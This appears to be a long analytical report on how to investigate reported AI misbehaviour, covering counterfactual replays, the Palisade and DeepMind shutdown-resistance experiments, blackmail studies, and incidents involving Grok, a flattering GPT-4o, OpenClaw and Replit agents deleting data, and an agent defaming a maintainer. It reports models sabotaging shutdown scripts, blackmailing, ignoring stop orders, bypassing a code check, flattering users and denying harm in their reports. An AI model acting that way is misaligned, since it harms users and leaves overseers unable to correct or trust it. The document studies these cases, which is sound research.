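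The best-known statement of the general argument is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper examines claims that AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which researchers took as evidence that she could combine words. The anecdote was true, but nobody had counted how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

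Summerfield and colleagues discuss the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and falsely told the worker it was blind. They point out that the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what other hints the model received.

They recommend that researchers report how often a behavior occurred, describe the circumstances, and include a control condition. They respond to the objection that one anecdote is enough when the worst case is what matters by giving the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. You have to see whether she does it again to know whether she is cheating or made a mistake.

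Summerfield and colleagues criticize laboratory studies, where researchers could have run more trials, and strong claims that models have a general tendency. They don't dispute that a single good log can establish that something happened. Their argument applies to the user's folder report only if she, or someone sharing her post, also claims to know why it happened.

### How a counterfactual replay works

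A counterfactual replay supplies the missing draws. For the stale note, it would go like this:

1. Find the step where the run turned towards deletion. Here that is the plan at step 12, not the delete command at step 15.
2. Restore the context exactly as the model received it at step 12, and use the same weights and sampling settings.
3. Draw 50 outputs and count the plans that include deleting `old_data`.
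4. Replace the stale note with a harmless one of the same length, in the same place, and change nothing else. Simply cutting the note would also shorten the context, which might have an effect of its own.
5. Draw 50 more outputs and count again.
6. Compare the two rates.

Suppose the model chooses deletion 18 times in 50 with the stale note and once in 50 without it. The rates are 36% and 2%, a difference of 34 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates, with $n$ draws for each, is

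$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}} = 0.34 \pm 0.14$$

or roughly 20 to 48 points. The formula is a little crude when one of the counts is as low as 1, but a method designed for small counts gives nearly the same answer, 19 to 48.

The two rates also help explain the one deletion the user cares about. If they are exact, at least $(0.36 - 0.02)/0.36$, or about 94%, of the deletions that happen with the note present would not have happened without it. So the note very probably caused this deletion, even though the model usually leaves the folder alone when the note is present. Someone who reran the original context once would have a 64% chance of seeing no deletion.

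With only 5 draws per condition, the most likely result is two deletions against none, and the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 83 points, which includes no effect. Testing more explanations also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an investigator runs independent tests of all six explanations, each at 95% confidence, and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

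Changing one element at a time can also miss a real cause. If the stale note and the cleanup request are each enough to cause the deletion, removing only one doesn't change the rate, so neither appears to be a cause. Singh and colleagues found something similar. Changing the country in the company's file from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it noticeably lowered the rate once they had removed several stronger influences. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together.

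*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating bad acts by AI systems, also warns that an edit can remove a factor incompletely, as when the investigator deletes a note but leaves a later message that quotes it, or change something she didn't mean to change. Even changing how a piece of text is labeled can affect a model's response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers kept a wrong claim identical and changed only whether it appeared as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or memory. This shifted the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

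To test whether the model itself is at fault, the investigator would give the same context to a different model, since editing the context can't test that explanation. When Singh and colleagues did this with the investor email, DeepSeek v3.2, another open model, never raised the concerns that Kimi K2.5 often did.

### When the agent takes a different path

Recorded tool outputs are enough to replay one step, because the context already contains everything the model needs. They may not be enough when the replayed model does something new. Suppose that without the stale note the model starts to search the project for references to `old_data` before acting on it. The original agent never ran that search, so the record has no result to return.

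One way to test a suspected cause is to replay a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system for improving how agents manage their context, keeps the recorded run fixed up to one decision, edits only what the model receives at that point, and compares the decisions made with and without the edit. It argues that a full rerun is expensive and hard to interpret, since later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. But comparing single decisions can't show whether an agent that spares a folder at step 12 would delete it at step 20.

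To find that out, the investigator has to rebuild the environment, with copies of the files, the same tools and substitutes for outside services. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the missing tool results. This lets the run continue, but what happens next depends partly on another model's guesses.

Rebuilt copies of an environment can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so comparing them only with each other can miss an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of 24 runs in a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each state several times and had a fixed script, rather than a language model, continue from there. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed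 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original.

The mismatches never changed whether the task ultimately succeeded, and the experiment didn't test whether they would change a real model's behavior. The result is therefore a reason to check a replay against the original run, but it doesn't show that replays generally fail. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines the same problem in archived failures of coding agents, to determine which reconstructed contexts are faithful enough to analyze.

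A successful repair doesn't prove a cause either. In *ReplayRCA*, the investigator restores the state before a suspect step, swaps in a better action and has the same agent continue from there several times. The paper credits a diagnosis if the swap works, but acknowledges that the repaired step need not be the original cause. Having the agent back up `old_data` at step 14 would save the user's files whatever had led to the deletion.

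### The shutdown experiments

The clearest example of what a rerun can change is a study of models that interfered with their own shutdown. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Palisade gave each model some simple math problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. The model could let this happen or tamper with the shutdown script and finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the script in 79 of 100 initial runs.

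Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Palisade had also told the models to finish the problems, and they couldn't both finish and shut down, so the sabotage may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a desire to survive. Summerfield and colleagues made this criticism of shutdown tests in general. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

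Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the duller explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They built a close copy of Palisade's environment in which the model fetched each problem with a command, `./next_task`. The third time it did so, a message warned that the next use would shut the machine down, before the model could submit its answers. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to run the command anyway. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

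| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Explicit statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

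Gemini complied every time in Palisade's test but only 84% of the time in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's because they defined compliance more strictly. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda also counted runs in which the model looked around the file system first. The 93% of runs that failed under the original instructions also include many attempts to submit answers early or save results.

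With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 runs. Given no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%. Gemini's reasoning also suggested that unclear instructions contributed to the failures. It included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failed runs under the original instructions, and in 89% of those after an advance warning.

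Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the behavior in this environment and that the behavior offers little evidence of a drive to survive. The results support that, with some reservations. The new instructions that raised the figure from 84% to 100% both stated the priority and told the model to keep running `./next_task`. In some earlier failures, the model had done nothing at all, apparently as its way of accepting shutdown, so part of the rise may reflect a clearer explanation of how to comply.

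The last condition in the table is evidence against a general wish to keep running, but it can't distinguish confusion about instructions from a single-minded drive to finish the task, since a model with either would have no reason to resist once the task was done. A commenter on the post argued that a model might work out that shutdown would interfere with its goal and still give more weight to an explicit order. Nanda replied that he is much less worried if models reliably follow the order over the goal. They disagreed more about how dangerous a goal is when a sentence in the prompt can override it than about the data.

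#### Palisade's answer and later tests

Palisade had already tried clearer instructions before Rajamanoharan and Nanda published. When told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. The tested models disabled the script more often when the instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. They also resisted more when told that they would never run again. This seems to conflict with the fourth row of the table, but the prompt there also gave an explicit order of priority. The threat may matter only when the instructions leave priorities unclear. Palisade also thought the models had probably inferred that the threat was fictional.

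Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than their own prompts. Both teams could therefore truthfully say they had clarified the instructions and still report different results, and a reader needed the exact wording to understand why. The two teams held similar views on the survival drive. Palisade, replying to a comment on its post, described the drive as one hypothesis, and mostly not a good explanation of what it had found.

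Palisade followed up with a paper on thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction overrode all others. Thorstad objects that this is one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. This is a fair limit on how far the results generalize, but Grok 4's 72% also shows that an explanation fitting Gemini and o3 doesn't apply unchanged to every model.

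A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, reran Palisade's shutdown tests using Palisade's public code. The resulting report, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs when instructed to allow shutdown, and in 0 of 100 with instructions modeled on DeepMind's. Palisade had reported 23.4% from 1,000 runs for the first condition. *Shutdown resistance revisited* attributes the gap to its smaller sample, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so a difference in the model or setup may have contributed.

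#### What the openness made possible

In this experiment, Palisade wrote the instructions, chose the conflict between them, and could repeat the test as often as it liked. Unlike the user with the missing folder, it therefore had nearly every input from the start. The rates don't indicate how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use.

Palisade also released its code and unfiltered transcripts, which is why the dispute moved so quickly. Before the code was available, Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked out the environment from the transcripts. A commenter on Palisade's post rewrote the prompt as a task with points for allowing shutdown and published the changed lines. The commenter then added the warning that the model would never run again, and shutdown avoidance didn't rise appreciably. Nobody could check the TaskRabbit story in these ways.

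### What tests of transcripts have found

Most research on why agents fail still relies on reading finished transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a common method in which a person or a language model gives each transcript a label, such as "history error accumulation". But the same events can also occur in successful runs. One project derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 transcripts and reported that verification failures appeared frequently even in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. The coders also disagreed about how many papers changed the history in any way, so the counts are approximate.

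When researchers have tested the obvious explanation for a model's misbehavior, it has often turned out wrong. In one series of experiments, models in fictional companies blackmailed a person who planned to shut them down, and their reasoning included sentences about self-preservation. *Thought Branches* (2025) removed such sentences and resampled the reasoning from that point, repeating the removal if the idea came back. The sentences had a negligible effect on the decision to blackmail. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports another experiment on models facing deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

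That essay lists ten cases in which concerning behavior had a more benign explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list doesn't show how often suspicion is mistaken. The results also come from a fairly small group of researchers, since Singh and Kroiz did their work under Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who are responsible for two of the ten cases.

One investigation in the essay found that the suspicion was justified. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic code check to a software library, but existing errors in the library blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. When the researchers reduced the number of errors step by step, the workaround rate fell smoothly, as expected if the amount of work was putting the model off. They then gave the model chances to hide what it had done, which it didn't take. They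 concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model was working against its developer. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on six environments of this kind, describes the general procedure as reading the model's reasoning for hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment.

These tests take a lot of work, and one hope is that researchers could inspect a model's internal activity instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?* using an automated system that draws 30 responses to each prompt, flags unexpected behavior, and runs 5 to 15 edits to find what drives it. They then asked AI agents to predict which edits would change the behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding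 mistakes, and the tools might help more with complicated deception. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive only. They treat the rates measured in their own experiments as ground truth, but not the explanations those experiments produce.

### What a test needs from the report

People who want fuller reports can reply, with good reason, that nobody can run any of these tests without the fields. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the ability to replicate a flagged incident "far from given". It says that, at a minimum, someone must have saved the full message history and a snapshot of the files. Terrace's work on Nim supports this side as much as the other. Unlike earlier researchers, he counted, but he could do so only because he had recorded every interaction.

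A replay needs all seven fields except the attempt count, because the investigator's own 50 draws measure how often the behavior occurs on that input. The investigator can't tell from those draws how many other wordings the reporter tried before finding this one, which matters for judging how typical the input is. Even with every field, the investigator can't run the replay if the provider has retired the model.

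The two positions are therefore compatible. A reader who treats a report as a lead asks for more information than many readers would think to request, but should wait for the test before judging the cause, even when the behavior is dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues considered the argument that the stakes justify counting any evidence of scheming, and rejected it because how bad an outcome would be doesn't affect how good the evidence is. A company can still act before deciding on the cause. It could start requiring confirmation for every deletion the same day, which would protect users whether the note, the prompt or the model caused the behavior.

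Such a precaution won't always be enough. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until the user approves them will probably work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that if the agent was knowingly getting around its instructions, it would get around the filter too, and the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

When a report omits some fields, an investigator could follow the approach of the DeepMind experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't have Palisade's code, so before changing anything they checked that Palisade's original instructions still produced strong resistance in their own version. If the investigator lacks the operator's system prompt, she could write a plausible one and see whether the agent still deletes `old_data` at a noticeable rate. If it does, she can change parts of her setup to look for the cause,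 although the cause she finds might be specific to her reconstruction. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether the missing prompt was the cause or her other guesses were wrong.

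## Real cases in which one disclosed field changed the explanation

How much a report should contain depends partly on how often an omitted field would have changed the verdict on the cause. If this is rare, short forms lose little, but if it is common, many of the explanations people settle on in the first week are wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the evidence comes from a few incidents with deployed products in which someone later disclosed a missing field.

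### A changed prompt at xAI

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of white genocide in South Africa when people on X asked it about other things. The replies alone fit several explanations. xAI might have trained Grok on data full of such claims, Grok might have picked them up from the posts it was answering, or someone at the company, which Elon Musk owns, might have told it to bring them up.

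Two days later xAI announced that someone had altered the bot's system prompt without authorization. The company said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 (quoted in Neowin, 2025) and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (reproduced by IT-Online). An altered prompt explains both the sudden onset and the off-topic replies, which training data would explain poorly unless xAI had also replaced the weights that night.

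xAI described what the new instruction did without giving its wording, and it didn't name the person responsible, so readers have only the company's word for the cause. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The missing wording soon mattered. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. With the wording in hand, anyone could have checked whether it covered more than South Africa.

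xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That gave the public one of the seven fields in advance of the next incident.

### A published prompt that was incomplete

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to the public prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on people who had manipulated it. The next day, Czopek (2025) reported the new instruction in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* and judged that the material Grok aggregates and its training, including how xAI told it to respond, had probably played a role.

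Later that week xAI gave a third account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. They stayed live for 16 hours. So the scaffold had added instructions to the context. People who read the public file had blamed a line that really was in it, but the company blamed other instructions.

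The company's account differs from Musk's. Maginative (2025) reproduces a July 12 post in which Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the underlying model that xAI adapts into Grok. Both accounts could be partly right, since the weights might have made the behavior easy to trigger and the old instructions might have triggered it. The new public line could also have contributed, because xAI had added it only days before.

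Four sets of reruns on the same version of Grok, with both prompt changes, with neither, and with each alone, would separate the effects of the two changes. Running the same four sets on another company's model would show how much of the behavior depended on Grok's weights. To do the Grok reruns, an outsider would need the exact old instructions, the code that inserted them, and access to the version that ran that night.

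### Three explanations for a flattering GPT-4o

When ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI and its staff gave three explanations in less than a week. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday users had posted enough examples that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes him as calling the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

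The first explanation was the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Simon Willison (2025), who writes a widely read blog on AI, then obtained extracted copies of the prompts from before and after the fix and published a comparison. The older prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user during the conversation, which seems likely to encourage flattery.

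On April 29 OpenAI gave a different reason in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback when it adjusted the model's personality. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

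Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings favor the flattering reply by 2 points. Two changes each shift 20% of the total weight to the ratings. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so each would pass a separate test. Together they put the flattering reply ahead, because $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$.

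The explanation depended on the model version and a record of what had changed in it. Users couldn't have reported either, because the name "GPT-4o" stayed the same. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and it didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had included too little information.

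The prompt explanation had seemed convincing partly because, according to OpenAI, the new prompt it introduced late on Sunday removed much of the harm before the company restored the old model. But an instruction not to flatter can suppress a habit that came from training, so the success of the fix doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problem. OpenAI's training explanation is better supported, though the company called it an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases.

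#### Where thin reports were right

A typical complaint about the GPT-4o update was a screenshot with no version, prompt, settings or number of attempts. The users were right, even though better-documented evidence had suggested the update was fine. OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

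Thin reports were enough to support the users' claims that ChatGPT had started to flatter people and that the latest update was to blame. The change had reached everyone at once, so any reader could check the behavior in ChatGPT, and a date was enough to connect it to the release. OpenAI didn't need a settled cause to act either, and decided to restore the old model four days after the rollout began, before it had published any explanation. But the complaints couldn't show which training change mattered, and OpenAI needed to know that to avoid repeating the mistake.

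### A lost instruction and a shared database

Summer Yue's screenshots of her OpenClaw agent looked like plain disobedience. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to Willison (2026), between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, while it kept issuing commands. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

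Yue supplied the missing information herself. Goldman (2026) reported that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox without trouble, but Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered the compaction she blamed for the loss of her instruction. Her account would also explain why the trial went well, since the test inbox was small enough to leave the instruction in the context. The two inboxes presumably differed in other ways too, so the comparison supports her explanation without proving it.

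Her explanation may be incomplete. Another user on X suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied that she had deleted every such line she could find from the agent's instruction files, but might have missed one. A leftover line and the loss of the prohibition could together have caused the deletions.

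Compaction also doesn't obviously explain the last three minutes. Her orders to stop were new, so an earlier summary could not have dropped them. The scaffold may have held her messages until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and continued. The model's context at 6:02 p.m. would show which happened.

Accounts of the harm also differ. Goldman wrote that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete her emails. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds reported agent failures as experiments, puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

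Replit's coding agent looked disobedient in a similar way. In July 2025 it deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Wang and colleagues tested an account in which the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

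In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, an agent that runs the project's tests to check its bug fix wipes the live records. Current models did so in about half of the sessions where the tests shared the live database and in none of the 15 where the tests used a temporary one. That changes the remedy, because separate databases protect the customer even if the agent becomes no more obedient. But when the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside their makers' coding tools, both models asked for permission and wiped nothing. So a shared database can lead to the loss, but an agent that respects the freeze can still prevent it.

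### A persona file that left the cause in dispute

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the pull request because an AI agent had evidently written it. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw and acting autonomously.

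At first nobody knew who owned the agent or what instructions it had. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh suggested that its persona file, SOUL.md, might explain its behavior. OpenClaw agents read this file at the start of each session and can rewrite it. An agent whose file defined it as a gifted programmer might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity. Others suspected that a person had written the post.

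The operator then came forward anonymously and released the file, which Shambaugh reproduced in full in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The file includes the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with advice to hold strong opinions and champion free speech. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said they answered the agent's messages with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

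Without the file, the natural reading of the post was that a model had turned on a person of its own accord. The file makes it look more like an agent was playing a combative part that somebody had given it. The model's weights still matter, though, since Shambaugh points out that the file contains no order to be malicious and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

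Shambaugh was still unsure. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent's request, its attack and a later apology all came during 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and typed them. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages throughout, and might have invented the file. Outsiders have logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub.

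The agent wrote on GitHub that the operator had corrected it only after the incident, which gives the operator's story a little support. But agents' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions and omitted or denied it in its final message in 77 of them.

Shambaugh's 75% also covers two possible histories of the file. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added some of them itself over successive edits. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" was added. A dated history of the file would show which happened, which matters for deciding whether to supervise operators or stop agents from editing their own instructions. The operator also rotated between several models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*,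 so anyone testing the file would first have to know which one was running that day.

This case is evidence that disclosing one field, even a revealing one, is not usually enough to judge the cause. It is weaker evidence that full disclosure would also be insufficient, because the operator's messages and the file's history stayed private. The Hugging Face break-in is a better test of full disclosure, since METR read about 1,300 transcripts and still couldn't be sure of the agents' motives. Shambaugh thinks exactly how autonomous the agent was matters more to safety researchers than to the public, because personalized defamation is now easy to produce either way.

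### Why the cases give no rate

The largest check of public reports so far suggests that their basic story is usually right. Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's own review or the victim's account. The agents confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually on a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was headlined as an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

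Those figures mostly concern whether an event happened as described. A victim's account would still pass the check if she misunderstood why her agent deleted something, because that account is the source. Missing details matter more when someone tests the cause. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 108 cases, and in 51 of them none of five current models caused the harm at first. Eleven of the 51 needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the chat window displays images automatically.

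The Grok, GPT-4o, Yue, Replit and Matplotlib cases can't show how often the first explanation is wrong. Each is included only because someone disclosed a field, and companies and operators choose when to do that. Suppose the first explanation is wrong in 100 of 1,000 incidents. If the people who hold the records publish 20% of those that overturn the first explanation and 2% of the rest, the public sees 20 overturned explanations and 18 confirmed ones. More than half of the known cases then involve a reversal, although the true rate is 10%. If companies instead hide embarrassing records, publishing 1% of those that overturn the explanation and 5% of the rest, the public sees one reversal in 46 cases.

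Some disputes are never resolved. News reports blamed an outage at Amazon's cloud service on Kiro, the company's coding tool, which had supposedly chosen to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both could be true, since loose controls may have allowed the tool to act. Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce a version of the case because reports included the harmful command but little of the session before it. Among newer incidents, the Australian government's investigation into an OpenAI agent's access to government health portals, which began in September 2026, is still open.

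Larger collections also have a selection problem. In *Scheming in the wild*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that incident databases lean towards events that make news, such as novel or emotive ones. They instead searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained terms related to scheming, and included a screenshot or a shared chat. This finds incidents the press would miss, but users who took the same behavior for an ordinary bug would be less likely to use those terms. The 698 incidents also lack the later disclosures that would show how many first impressions were wrong.

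A company could run a fairer test by drawing 100 misbehavior reports at random from those its users have sent, asking readers to name the cause of each, then showing them the full record and counting how many answers change. This would measure how often the missing fields change the explanation, though only for one company's products and only for misbehavior that users report.

### Who held the deciding field

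In most of the cases above, the people who first reported the behavior didn't have the field that changed the explanation. People who saw Grok's replies couldn't have supplied the altered prompt, and Shambaugh had no access to the agent's file because the agent belonged to someone else. The exceptions are Yue, whose agent ran on her own computer, and Replit's customer, whose database the agent deleted.

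| Case | Deciding field | Who held it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | System prompt | xAI | Company statement, without the wording |
| Grok praising Hitler, July 2025 | System prompt, including text added by upstream code | xAI | Company statement |
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model version, with its training changes | OpenAI | Company's second post |
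| Replit database, July 2025 | Tool calls and outputs, showing which database the commands reached | Replit and its customer | Customer's account, confirmed in part by the chief executive |
| Yue's email, February 2026 | Full conversation, including the compaction summary | Yue | Her own posts, with the summary's role inferred |
| Matplotlib post, February 2026 | Persona file, which served as both system prompt and memory (cause still disputed) | Anonymous operator | Operator's post |

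## Whether a reported behavior can be reproduced, and how often it occurs

An outsider can seldom repeat a reported session word for word, because the provider may have replaced the model, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. But a reader may still be able to learn how often the behavior occurs on that input. Three of the seven fields (model version, sampling settings and attempt count) help with this to different degrees. That gives a user who has just lost a folder a reason to look them up, even though they matter mainly to someone who wants to run the input again.

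### What a model name refers to

Developers who call a model through a programming interface (API) send its name with each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed set of weights. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. The two can look identical. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while its successor's name, `claude-sonnet-4-6`, refers to a fixed snapshot. Under the older rule, given in Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company moved aliases to a new snapshot, typically within a week of its release.

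Google's aliases can switch to a newer generation of model. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. An April report and a June report that both use this alias would therefore describe different models.

Even an exact model name can misidentify the model that ran. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose a developer had set her agent to use 3.7, and it deleted a folder on October 9. If she copied the model name from her settings into a report, she would unknowingly name the wrong model. Readers could correct the mistake if she also gave the date, because Google's public release notes record the switch. A form that asks for the version should therefore ask for the date and time as well.

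The software around a fixed model snapshot can still change. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model name but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells developers who notice unexpected behavior from a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

### Retirement

Providers also withdraw models, and after that no outsider can run them. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* publish minimum notice periods. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates and says Google will give advance notice of the exact date.

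| Developer | Notice before retirement | What happens to a request afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialized variants, but possibly 2 weeks for previews | The standard API no longer accepts it |
| Anthropic (December 2026) | At least 60 days for publicly released models | It fails with an error |
| Google (October 2026) | Advance notice of unstated length | In some cases, a newer model answers it |

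OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the minimum in its policy for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI's list gives no reason in this case.

Several experiments behind the current understanding of AI misbehavior have already become hard to repeat. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Palisade's shutdown test, on February 19, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.1, the subject of one of the blackmail experiments, on August 5. On December 11, OpenAI plans to withdraw o3, another model from Palisade's test, and the GPT-5 snapshot that the stroke researchers recorded. However, they used the snapshot through Microsoft's Azure service, which may follow a different schedule.

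Sixty days is also short compared with the weeks or months METR expects a full inquiry to take, so a model could become unavailable while investigators are still negotiating access to the logs.

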